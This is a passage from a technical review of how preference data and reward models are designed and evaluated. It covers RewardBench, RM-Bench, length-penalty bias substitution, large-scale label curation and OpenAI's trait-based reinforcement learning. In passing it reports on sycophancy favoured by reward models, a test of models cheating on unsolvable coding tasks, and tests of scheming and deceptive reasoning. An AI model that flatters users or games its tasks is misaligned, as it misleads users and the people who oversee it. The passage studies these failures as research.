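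A stricter option is to multiply the reward by zero when a response fails an essential criterion, as in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026). The lengthy agreement about the wall would then score zero, however much friendly detail it contained. But if every response in a group fails, they all get zero and GRPO has no differences to learn from. The developer also has to decide which criteria are essential, and a mistake there does more harm than a slightly wrong weight.

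### Where the weights come from

Combining dimensions into one training signal requires someone to decide how much each one counts, which brings back the unexplained overall judgement that naming dimensions was supposed to replace. Experts do not always set these weights consistently. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) compared the weights in 48 expert-written rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. The average correlation was only about 0.2, and in 10 rubrics it was negative.

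Developers can fit the weights to overall comparisons instead. ArmoRM's gating network learned its weights from ten datasets of preference pairs. Jia and colleagues let the grader set the weights, guided by a meta-rubric. They chose that meta-rubric by how well the grader's verdicts matched about 2,000 human preferences. This approach carries over the labellers' trade-offs, including any the designer wanted to correct.

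The last option is to let the grader combine the criteria, and the evidence for this is fairly good. This method, called implicit aggregation, performed best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments. In the medical study, having a grader score the whole checklist at once recovered nearly 40% of the lost appropriateness, slightly more than grouping the same criteria. But developers can't read the weights from such a grader. To learn how much weight it gives truth relative to detail, they have to change one of them at a time and see how the score changes.

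OpenAI's rules make more of the judgement explicit. The team writes down that a polite refusal ranks above a judgemental one, so people can dispute that ranking, and the team can change it and refit the weights without new human comparisons. This works when a developer can rank the kinds of response in advance, which is much easier for refusals than for explanations or stories.

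## Measuring whether the design worked

Suppose a developer has added several hundred pairs in which correcting a false premise beats agreeing with it, and wants to know whether they helped. Measuring accuracy on held-out pairs takes the least work. A reward-model benchmark, a fixed set of comparisons built by someone else, is a harder test. Best-of-N selection is more informative still, because it shows which of a policy's own responses the reward model scores highest. The strongest evidence comes from training a policy and testing it on questions the developer did not write. Each of these measures takes more work than the one before, and many comparisons of preference datasets stop at a benchmark.

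Held-out accuracy is especially weak when the data is designed, because the held-out pairs usually contain the same confounded features as the training pairs.

### Reward-model benchmarks

Several results in earlier sections use *RewardBench* (2024), including NVIDIA's comparisons of different kinds of label. It has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Top scores soon passed 90%, after which further gains meant little.

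*Skywork-Reward-V2* compared 31 leading open reward models on RewardBench and on newer tests. Overall, models that scored higher on RewardBench also tended to score higher on the newer tests. But as RewardBench scores went from about 80 to above 90, results on the newer tests sometimes rose, fell or stayed the same. An earlier Skywork model with 8 billion parameters scored 93.1 on RewardBench and averaged 65.1 on six other tests, while a later one with 0.6 billion parameters scored 85.2 on RewardBench and averaged 68.6 on the other six. Of the top 20 models on RewardBench, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data, so their high scores were not independent of each other.

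Skywork had new models to promote, but others had already found the same problem. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after reinforcement learning. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2024 experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest policy.

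Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, blamed the usual way of building such tests, in which a strong model wrote the good response and a weak model wrote the bad one. A reward model could succeed by favouring the stronger model's style. For most of their own pairs, they had GPT-4o write both responses, one of them with a subtle error. In one example, the correct response says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the flawed one says it illustrates entanglement. A reward model gave the correct response 4.48 and the flawed one 4.47, but gave a longer version of the flawed response 4.66.

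The team prepared each response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and lists. They compared every version of the sound response with every version of the flawed one, then averaged the nine results within three conditions. In the easy condition, the sound response has the more elaborate style. In the normal condition, the styles match. In the hard condition, the flawed response is more elaborate, as with the brief correction and the lengthy agreement about the Great Wall.

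| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

The first model had the best average in the 2024 paper but did worse than guessing in the hard condition, and it was right on only 28.4% of hard mathematics pairs. SOLAR, by contrast, does better when the sound response is the plainer one. A developer who reports only the hard score therefore can't tell whether a reward model rewards content or brevity. The 2025 model shows that better training can close most of the gap.

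RM-Bench also gave a discouraging result for labelling by dimension. NVIDIA's Nemotron-4-340B-Reward produces separate scores for correctness and verbosity, so Liu and colleagues checked whether the correctness score separated sound responses from flawed ones. It did for safety, where one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies. In mathematics and code, the scores of sound and flawed responses largely overlapped, so the correctness score did not reliably detect subtle errors.

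*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the original test harder by giving the reward model four responses, only one of which is right, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the 1,865 prompts are previously unreleased requests from real users, and the team checked the prompts for overlap with 20 common evaluations. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the first version. The test has separate scores for six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

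The ties section has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Suppose a reward model scores red 5, green 2 and brown 1. Both right answers beat the wrong one, but a policy would gain more reward by switching from green to red than by switching from brown to green. To score well, a reward model has to leave a larger gap between right and wrong answers than between one right answer and another.

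Reporting the areas separately helps when comparing datasets. When the team trained its own reward models, one public data mixture was better for safety and staying on topic, while another was better for factual accuracy, a difference that an average would have hidden.

### Probing for separate dimensions

A ranking can't show which properties of a response the reward model has detected. To find out, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, built a benchmark called MRMBench. They train probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Xie and colleagues used for grading, to predict human ratings from the reward model's internal activity. The benchmark covers harmlessness and the five HelpSteer attributes, with one probe for each. Its easy version has two labels per dimension, such as correct and incorrect, and its hard version has three.

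No reward model ranked near the top on all six dimensions. A 2-billion-parameter model scored 74.5% on correctness in the easy version, among the best results, but 54.5% on harmlessness, close to chance. Some high scores are also uninformative. Five models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their classifiers gave every response the more common label.

Huo and colleagues also trained policies with ten reward models and found correlations above 0.8 between each dimension's score on the hard version and the policy's performance on that dimension. But the ten differed only in the amount of training data and in which of two base models they started from. The better reward models may have been better on every dimension. If so, the correlations are weak evidence that a probe for truthfulness predicts truthfulness in particular.

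Probing also cannot show how a reward model uses what it detects. If a probe can accurately classify verbosity, the model encodes it, but the model might reward verbosity, penalise it or ignore it. The model's scores on contrast pairs that differ in verbosity can show which of these it does.

### From reward scores to trained policies

Best-of-N selection tests the reward model on responses that a policy writes. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 responses to each prompt in seven standard evaluations, and used 113 reward models to pick among them. The policy's resulting performance correlated at 0.87 with the reward models' scores on RewardBench 2. That is strong, but most of the seven evaluations have checkable answers, so it is weak evidence about flattery or tone. The 113 models also varied widely in quality, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

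After reinforcement learning, the link was much weaker. The team used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, to train the same policy with 17 reward models. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to about the same level, near the 60.3 that DPO had achieved.

Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different base models, or when their training prompts differed. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a good reward model to their own base model. The same advice applies to comparing datasets, since such a mismatch could make the better dataset look worse.

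RM-Bench predicted the performance of trained policies somewhat better than RewardBench, with a correlation of 0.55 against 0.21. The result rests on only four reward models and was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The team also used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, which gave it some freedom in choosing the comparison.

### Why a fixed test set cannot show where a bias went

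*Reward Bias Substitution* gives a theoretical reason for some of these failures. Max Lamparth and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, analyse what happens when a developer removes one bias from a reward model. A common method measures how strongly the reward depends on length across a fixed set of responses, then subtracts that dependence:

corrected reward = r − g × length

where g is the measured dependence. On that set of responses, the corrected reward passes any check for length bias, because the method chose g to make it pass. But the trained policy writes its own responses, in which length may go together with other traits in a different way.

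Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality, each measured in standard deviations, although only quality matters. If the developer removes length from the sum and sets β to 1, the policy trained on the corrected reward writes responses one standard deviation shorter than a policy trained on the original reward. Any change in confidence and quality depends on how each was related to length in the starting policy's responses. The numbers below adapt the paper's proof.

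| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction works |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but so does unearned confidence |
| −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.2 | The bias moves from length to confidence |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The correction removes useful length |

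All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test set, so any score on that test set is the same for all four. Adding more labels, or even recording the true quality of every response in the test set, would still give four identical results, because the differences arise only in the policies' outputs.

This proves that scores on a fixed set cannot settle the question in general, but not that they usually mislead. The argument also applies only if the test responses differ from the starting policy's. If developers test on samples from that policy and know β, they can reweight the samples to estimate how the trained policy will behave, provided training doesn't move it too far from the starting policy.

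Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Doubling every score changes no ranking, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving β, so the policy moves further from its starting point. A correction that also rescales the scores can therefore change the policy without changing accuracy.

### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues tested the idea by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model in the RM-Bench table above supplied the reward, from which they subtracted a penalty:

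reward = r − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They set the penalty λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four policies at each level with different random seeds. The table shows how the averages changed as λ rose.

| Measure | No penalty | Highest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Response length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
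| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The penalty worked as intended, but it also made the policy slightly more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Reinforcement learning without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed this and called the penalty a success. Sycophancy did not change significantly.

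Whether the bias "moved" to confidence is less clear. Stated confidence rose by only 0.04, while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may give a small model less room to work out a fact. The team also set the penalty in advance instead of fitting it to the reward model's length bias. RM-Bench suggests that this reward model had little length bias left, so the experiment may partly show the effect of penalising useful length. In either case, a developer who measured only length would have missed the problem.

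### Re-testing published corrections

The team also re-tested two published corrections for length bias on five reward models, using best-of-N selection. One looked excellent by the usual measure, cutting the average absolute correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all responses to AlpacaEval prompts.

That figure pools responses to different prompts, whereas best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter responses, and for three of them this bias was stronger than their earlier bias towards longer ones. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all five favoured longer responses. Length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval fell for two reward models and rose for two, and accuracy on GSM8K dropped by 3.6 points for one. The other correction did better, improving results for four of the five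 reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. None reported enough information to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting.

- Five had at least one setting in which true performance fell, though for two of these the evidence came from the team's own re-tests.
- Twelve showed that the trained or selected responses had improved, but did not report enough about other biases.
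- The remaining 13 did not measure whether the policy's responses had improved.

None of the 30 measured how confident the policy's responses sounded, although shortening responses tends to remove hedging. Twelve of the methods improved the policy on the measures their authors chose, and many developers would reasonably accept a small rise in confidence in return. The survey doesn't show that most of the methods fail.

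### Data aimed at one dimension

Developers who write preference pairs about one dimension face a similar risk. Pairs that reward brief corrections may also teach a reward model to prefer curt answers, certainty or contradiction.

The likely side effect depends on the policy, and its direction can be counterintuitive. In the Great Wall example, the sycophantic response is the longer one. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 responses from eight models to people who had described a personal conflict in which Reddit users judged them to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. For this kind of advice, a preference for brevity could encourage sycophancy.

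However, the proof does not directly cover designing data, because it concerns subtracting a named feature from a reward model. New preference pairs retrain the model and, unlike subtraction, can teach it something it did not know, such as how to recognise a false premise. Good data may therefore avoid a side effect that a penalty would cause, or introduce a new one.

There is little direct evidence on data, but it supports the same conclusion. Besides the length-balancing result from Bu and colleagues, *Reward Bias Substitution* discusses recent reward models whose developers curated their data to control length. Some of these models favoured shorter responses and were worse at ranking a long, correct mathematics solution above a short, incorrect one. The researchers call this overcorrection, but acknowledge that a shift to some unmeasured feature would also fit the results.

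### Tracking several biases at once

*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) shows what a broader evaluation can look like. The method adjusts only the last layer of a reward model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score. It tracks seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging and sycophancy. For each new dataset, it finds which of these influence the scores most and reduces their effect, without using the preference labels.

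The team tested five reward models on three sets of pairs:

- The hard condition of RM-Bench.
- Seven parts of JudgeBiasBench, which cover length, appeals to authority, attractive presentation, assertiveness, sycophancy, emotional tone and concreteness.
- Arena-StyleConflict, which the team made from real votes on Arena. It contains 1,000 pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but the voter preferred the other one.

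Two other methods fine-tuned the same reward models on extra pairs. One made the pairs by recombining existing preference data, and the other by rewriting responses to change the tracked attributes. The table shows average accuracy.

| Test set | Original | Recombined pairs | Pairs built around the attributes | BiasReducer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RM-Bench, hard condition | 52.5 | 56.8 | 54.5 | 60.8 |
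| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0 | 71.6 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8 | 37.6 | 37.0 | 50.8 |

The pairs built around named attributes helped, but slightly less than the recombined pairs, and they made one of the five reward models worse on two of the test sets.

These scores overstate how well BiasReducer would work in ordinary use. The response labelled better is always the shorter one in Arena-StyleConflict and the plainer one in the hard condition of RM-Bench, so a reward model could improve on both by becoming biased towards short, plain responses. For JudgeBiasBench, a separate edit was chosen for each part of the benchmark after examining that part's responses. The JudgeBiasBench score therefore combines several edited versions of each reward model, while a developer training a policy needs one version that works for everything.

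The team's tests of trained policies are more convincing. The team trained two policies with GRPO, one using one of the reward models before editing and the other using the same model after editing. Claude Sonnet 5, which was not one of the reward models, judged the results. Lower scores are better for verbosity and sycophancy.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality, 1–10 | Unnecessary verbosity | Sycophancy | Words |
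| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

With the original reward model, both policies became wordier and more sycophantic. Editing the reward model removed most or all of that increase without lowering judged quality. This is a favourable case, because the reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, had gained more from editing than any other on two of the three test sets. The policy results also omit confidence, one of the seven attributes the method tracks and the one that rose in the length-penalty experiment.

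### What a sound evaluation reports

An evaluation of designed preference data should report at least the following.

- Dimensions that the data did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking length, confidence and sycophancy whichever bias a developer is trying to fix. For pairs about false premises, it also makes sense to check whether the policy still agrees with users who are right. A good result covers only the dimensions on the list, so the list itself belongs in the report.
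- The trained policy's own outputs, with and without the new data. Best-of-N selection is a cheaper substitute when a full training run costs too much. *Reward Bias Substitution* recommends using at least two starting policies from different model families, because the same reward model can help one and harm another. Several random seeds are also needed to tell a small side effect from chance.
- A baseline with an equal budget. The developer should train the same model on as many ordinary comparisons as the money for the designed pairs would have bought, counting expert time, rewriting and calls to AI graders. Otherwise an improvement may only show that more data helps. The project on Islamic ethical and legal traditions did not make this comparison.
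- Graders that took no part in training, so that the policy cannot score well by copying the quirks of the model that labelled its data. Switching to another company's model helps only if it has different quirks. For sycophancy, the evaluation also needs people or questions with known answers, because all the AI graders that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured the more agreeable response.

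## Controlled tests of design, curation and volume

When one preference dataset works better than another, the reason is usually unclear because the two differ in prompts, responses, labels and size. A few teams have changed one of these while keeping the others the same or nearly the same.

### Rewarding named traits

*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) is the clearest test of named behaviours. It covers fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction, fairness and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote conversations that put each trait under pressure in twelve domains, such as health, law, engineering and creative writing, and each conversation came with criteria for a good response. In one, a user drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical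 trial that the assistant cited earlier. Under the criteria, a good response clearly retracts the claim, invents no new citations and offers only claims that the user can check.

The team then ran reinforcement learning twice, from the same starting model and with the same amount of compute. The baseline run used only OpenAI's standard training mix, while the other run replaced 5% of that mix with trait conversations. The experiment therefore compares designed data with additional ordinary data. The reward came from scoring single responses against a rubric, not from preference pairs, so the result is more relevant to the use of named dimensions in general than to how to collect comparisons.

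Jagadeesh and colleagues tested the models on 53 evaluations built by other projects. They also trained a model whose 5% came only from health conversations, and tested it outside health.

| Trait conversations | Evaluations | Improved | Significant gains | Significant losses | Average change, in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All twelve domains | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | +9.1 |
| Health only | 19 | 17 | 14 | 1 | +11.3 |

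The health-only result is more surprising. The new data contained no code, but the score for not cheating on coding tasks with no honest solution rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Of the 53 evaluations, 16 use data from real ChatGPT traffic. The full trait model improved on 14 of those 16, by a smaller average of 3.6 points.

Another run changed only the reward, using the same trait conversations but rewarding general helpfulness and instruction-following. It produced no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative evaluations, while the trait rewards produced significant gains on seven. The difficult prompts therefore had no measurable effect by themselves, and the gains depended on the criteria. But the trait criteria were also specific to each conversation, so some of the benefit may come from having detailed criteria of any kind.

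This seems to conflict with HelpSteer2, where adding four attribute ratings to a single helpfulness rating brought no improvement. The prompts may explain the difference, because OpenAI's team asked for conversations in which generic helpfulness was not enough, so its traits could make a difference.

Part of the improvement came from more frequent refusals, which rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat. In cases where neither model refused, scores still rose on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, seven of those 20 tests measure the trained traits. On the other 13, the average gain was about 0.06, and there was almost no gain on the tests of scheming and of deceptive reasoning.

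The significance tests also account for variation between test samples but not between training runs, so a lucky run could explain some of the gap. The trait model improved at things nobody had targeted, such as software engineering, where its score on the SWE-Bench Pro test rose from 23% to 31%. This suggests that the new rewards improved general competence as well as the fifteen traits.

The team also tried to undo the training. A prompt telling the models to give poor medical guidance lowered the baseline's average on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, and the trait model's from 0.46 to 0.34. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice lowered the score on a general misalignment test by 0.36 for the comparison model and by 0.08 for the trait model. But the comparison model in the fine-tuning test had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might give the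 same protection. Jagadeesh and colleagues say that further work is needed to separate the effect of trait training from that of reinforcement learning in general.

### Size, noise and contrast in four older datasets

While OpenAI's experiment kept the amount of training fixed, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) varied the amount of data in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on increasingly large samples of four public datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, votes from Arena, and the safety dataset SafeRLHF.

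More data improved results on held-out pairs from the same dataset, though the larger models gained less from each doubling. SafeRLHF gained the most, 2.4% to 4.7% per doubling. On RewardBench, more pairs usually brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the scores. The choice of dataset mattered more than its size. UltraFeedback was best for chat, HH-RLHF for reasoning and SafeRLHF for safety at every sample size, and 10,000 pairs from SafeRLHF outperformed 140,000 from HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in their prompts, responses and labellers, so it isn't possible to tell from this experiment which of these made SafeRLHF so efficient.

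Shen and colleagues also reversed some of the labels at random. With 30% reversed, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy, which the researchers call extremely robust. That overstates the result, because random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model whose accuracy drops from 70% to 63% has kept 90% of its accuracy but lost about a third of its advantage over guessing.

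Their explanation is that random errors make a reward model less sure of its rankings without reversing them. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts as much. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer the brief correction about the Great Wall, and then 30% of the labels flip at random:

0.7 × 73% + 0.3 × 27% ≈ 59%

The gap between the two scores shrinks from 1 to 0.37, but the correction still scores higher, so accuracy on such a pair stays the same. However, a policy trained on the smaller gap gets a weaker training signal towards the correction.

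In a third experiment, the researchers trained reward models on pairs whose two responses had clearly different meanings, as measured by an embedding model, and compared the results with training on a random sample of the same size. The smallest model often did better with the dissimilar pairs, but the choice made little difference for models of a billion parameters or more. This is a crude test of designing contrast pairs, since dissimilar responses differ in many ways at once.

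### Curating 40 million pairs

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes a much larger experiment on the same question. Skywork's researchers gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and ended up with 26 million that they trusted. They wrote no new responses, so this is curation applied to volume. It worked like this:

1. Language models added five notes to each pair in an initial pool: the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is, what a good response needs, and how to judge this particular pair.
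2. People checked a small set of pairs. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves, and they discarded pairs they couldn't decide.
3. The researchers trained a reward model and looked at where it failed on the human-checked pairs. For each wrong answer they fetched eight similar pairs from the pool. For a right answer to which the model gave probability p, they fetched 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a pair it got right with 73% confidence brought in three.
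4. Several language models labelled the fetched pairs, with similar human-checked examples in front of them. The team repeated the cycle eight times and accumulated about a million pairs.
5. For the tens of millions left over, a second reward model, trained only on human-checked pairs, helped to filter the labels automatically. Language models judged pairs whose labels the first reward model disagreed with.

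The researchers tested curation on an early version with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs left the reward model no better than the one trained on the small seed dataset. Adding curated data kept improving the model, and the largest gains came from the automatic stage, which supplied most of the pairs. More data therefore helped only after the labels had been cleaned up.

An 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on only about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture. Those pairs were drawn from a much larger pool, however, so the result doesn't imply that collecting 290,000 comparisons would be enough to match it.

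Many of the discarded pairs were usable too. The team reversed the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. Reversing random labels would only have produced more random labels, so the original labels on those pairs must have been wrong more often than right.

### What the annotators needed

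Rerunning the whole pipeline with one part missing would have taken too many resources, so the researchers tested its parts only in the first cycle. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the seed model. Showing the language models similar human-checked examples improved on plain AI labelling by 0.9 points.

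They then varied what the human annotators had to work with. The same people curated three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No new curation (the starting reward model) | 71.0 | – |
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also the five notes, including the desired attributes | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full protocol | 74.2 | +3.2 |

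The third row is weak evidence that naming dimensions helps. The notes added only 0.7 points, and reward models trained on the three sets already differed by up to 0.6 points before any curation. The notes also contained more than a list of desired attributes. The increase from 1.1 to 3.2 is much harder to attribute to chance, and it came from letting annotators check facts. A search engine would help an annotator who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but a note saying that the response should be accurate would not.

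Fewer than 20 annotators worked for about nine months, together labelling 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week at $0.10 to $0.70 a pair. That comes to roughly 100,000 pairs for well under $100,000, far less than it would cost to label 26 million pairs by hand.

The results support curation less strongly where people reasonably disagree, which is also where WorldPM's forum votes stopped helping. The annotators prioritised pairs with objective answers and little controversy, which make up about three quarters of the data, and the researchers suspect that the benchmarks also favour clear preferences. Many labels also came from strong language models with search tools, so some of the improvement comes from those models' knowledge and would not come from filtering alone.

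The researchers mention one observation that favours design, though they consider it too preliminary to rely on. When they mixed pairs with opposite preferences, the reward models tended to learn superficial features such as formatting. Writing down the intended preference for each pair beforehand helped to avoid this.

Skywork's finished reward model gives each response a single score without using any criteria. It averaged 84.1 on RewardBench 2, against 82.1 for the best version of LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter model that grades responses against written criteria. LMUnit was better on factual accuracy (87.2 against 84.6) and much better on questions with several right answers, while Skywork's model was much better on precise instructions. Jia and colleagues' later rubric system did better on average, but a reward model trained on enough clean comparisons evidently doesn't need named criteria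 at grading time to be good.

### Specifying behaviour by example

Skywork's researchers decided which labels were right. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, leave the labels alone and decide how much each should count. They start with 155,577 comparisons by Arena users and a much smaller target set that represents what the developer wants. Training then minimises

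loss = Σ wᵢ × (Bradley–Terry loss on comparison i)

where wᵢ is the weight of comparison i. All weights start at 1. After a stretch of training, the method works out how the loss on the target set would have changed if each comparison had counted slightly more. It raises the weights that would have helped and lowers the others, then repeats the process over several training runs. A weight can fall to zero but not below it, so the method can ignore a bad label but cannot reverse it.

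For one target, the team used 6,796 comparisons in science, mathematics and code, labelled by qualified people or by checking the answer. Another 6,796 served as the test set. Training on the Arena votes with equal weights gave a test loss of 0.6631, only slightly better than the 0.693 expected from guessing. Learned weights reduced it to 0.5572. In a separate comparison, weighting reached a test loss of 0.578, while the best of the methods that keep only the most useful pairs reached 0.619. When those methods discarded most of the data, the remaining pairs tended to favour longer responses, so the reward model could use length as a misleading shortcut.

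Here the developer supplies examples instead of naming a dimension. To make a reward model prefer corrections of false premises, they would assemble a few hundred pairs like the one about the Great Wall, with the right answers marked. The method would then find the Arena votes that push a reward model towards that preference and give them more weight. This suits qualities that people recognise but can't easily describe, an advantage that Bai and colleagues also saw in overall comparisons. But if every correction in the target set is short, the method may give more weight to votes for short answers, so the target pairs need to be chosen as carefully as designed training pairs.

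Driss and colleagues tested whether it is enough to train directly on the target pairs, using a base of 33,000 Arena comparisons. For each budget of target pairs, they compared training on all of them, using all of them to set the weights, and using 250 to set the weights and the rest for training. The split had the lowest test loss at every budget. So using a small set of target pairs to set the weights improves on direct training alone, but doesn't replace it.

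The team also tried the method on cheap labels by having Gemini 3 Flash relabel the Arena pairs, and it agreed with the voters 68% of the time. Without weighting, adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human labels made the reward model worse, despite more than tripling the data. With weighting, the combined set worked best. Adding comparisons that Arena had flagged as coming from bots could also make the model worse, and weighting nearly always corrected this.

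Most of these experiments used a reward model with only half a billion parameters, but the weights carried over to models of up to 7 billion, and a simple rule that predicts a comparison's weight from its text worked on new comparisons. A larger limitation is that the team measured the loss of reward models and did not train a policy. The science test set also came from the same sources as the target set, so part of the improvement may be adaptation to the writing and labelling style of those sources.

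### The same number of pairs, built differently

Two teams used DPO to test how changes in the data affect a trained policy. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) varied the labels, the prompts and the choice of responses separately, keeping the number of pairs fixed in each comparison. The policy had 8 billion parameters, and the responses came from it and 16 other models.

For the labels, they changed only the instructions to a 70-billion-parameter AI grader. The table shows the policy's average on five benchmarks after training.

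| How the grader worked | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No preference training | 34.0 |
| Scored each response alone, without guidelines | 43.5 |
| Scored two responses together, without guidelines | 41.5 |
| Scored two together, with general guidelines and an explanation | 41.2 |
| Scored two together, with detailed guidelines for the task and an explanation | 40.3 |

Giving the AI grader detailed criteria lowered the result by 0.9 points, which is some evidence against spelling out dimensions. He et al. suggest that a checklist narrows the grader's judgement. But language models wrote the criteria, and the team tested them only in the two-response format, which did worse anyway. Liu et al. likewise found little benefit on RM-Bench from rubrics written in one step.

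The choice of responses mattered more. The grader scored responses from 0 to 9, and pairs whose scores differed by two or three points worked better than pairs with smaller or larger gaps, which agrees with the studies of best-of-N pairs. Pairs did 9.4 points better when the preferred response scored at least 8 than when it scored 6 or less.

Mixing sources also helped, provided that neither source was always preferred. Pairing one of the policy's own responses with one from another model gave an average of 29.4 on three benchmarks. The average fell to 23.4 when the policy's response was always preferred, and to 15.9 when it was always rejected. In both cases the policy could learn to recognise the source instead of the quality. When its own responses were always rejected, DPO also kept making them less probable.

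He and colleagues then combined their best choices in a dataset of 14,000 pairs. A model trained on it scored 5.3 points higher than one trained on 14,000 pairs built the ordinary way. Ordinary preference training had raised the starting model's score by 6.3 points, so careful construction nearly doubled the benefit of the same number of pairs. The extra gain was about 7 to 9 points on the three benchmarks scored by AI graders, but 1.6 and 2.3 points on the two collections of mostly checkable tasks. The team had picked each setting by its results on these benchmarks, which makes the final total look somewhat better than it would on fresh tests.

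In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) studied which existing preference pairs to keep. They trained the same models with the same settings on five open DPO datasets, then tested them on 14 benchmarks, mostly of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Models trained on TuluDPO, the largest dataset, performed best on average. In most of the datasets, an independent reward model agreed with the stated preference in only 70% to 80% of pairs.

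The team's own mixture, UltraMix, draws on all five. The table shows how it developed, with averages for two base models.

| Training data | Llama, 8 billion parameters | Qwen, 7 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before DPO | 50.1 | 56.6 |
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 59.6 |
| 170,000 pairs, filtered by prompt quality and reward score | 54.2 | 60.5 |
| The same, plus 17,000 pairs in mathematics and code | 55.4 | 61.6 |
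| The same, plus 3,000 pairs in reasoning and information-seeking | 56.0 | 62.1 |

The final mixture is 30% smaller than TuluDPO, but training on it gave better results for all eight models that the team tried. On the Llama model, filtering added 0.2 points over TuluDPO, and the 20,000 pairs chosen to fill gaps added another 1.9. The largest single improvement was on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the score rose from 57% to 63%, mostly because of filtering.

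The researchers chose the extra pairs after seeing where the first version fell short on the same benchmarks, so they partly fitted the dataset to the test. They also did not compare UltraMix with a random sample of equal size from the five datasets. And they designed UltraMix by type of task rather than by behaviour. A balanced supply of mathematics and code pairs may contain no examples of a user stating a false belief.

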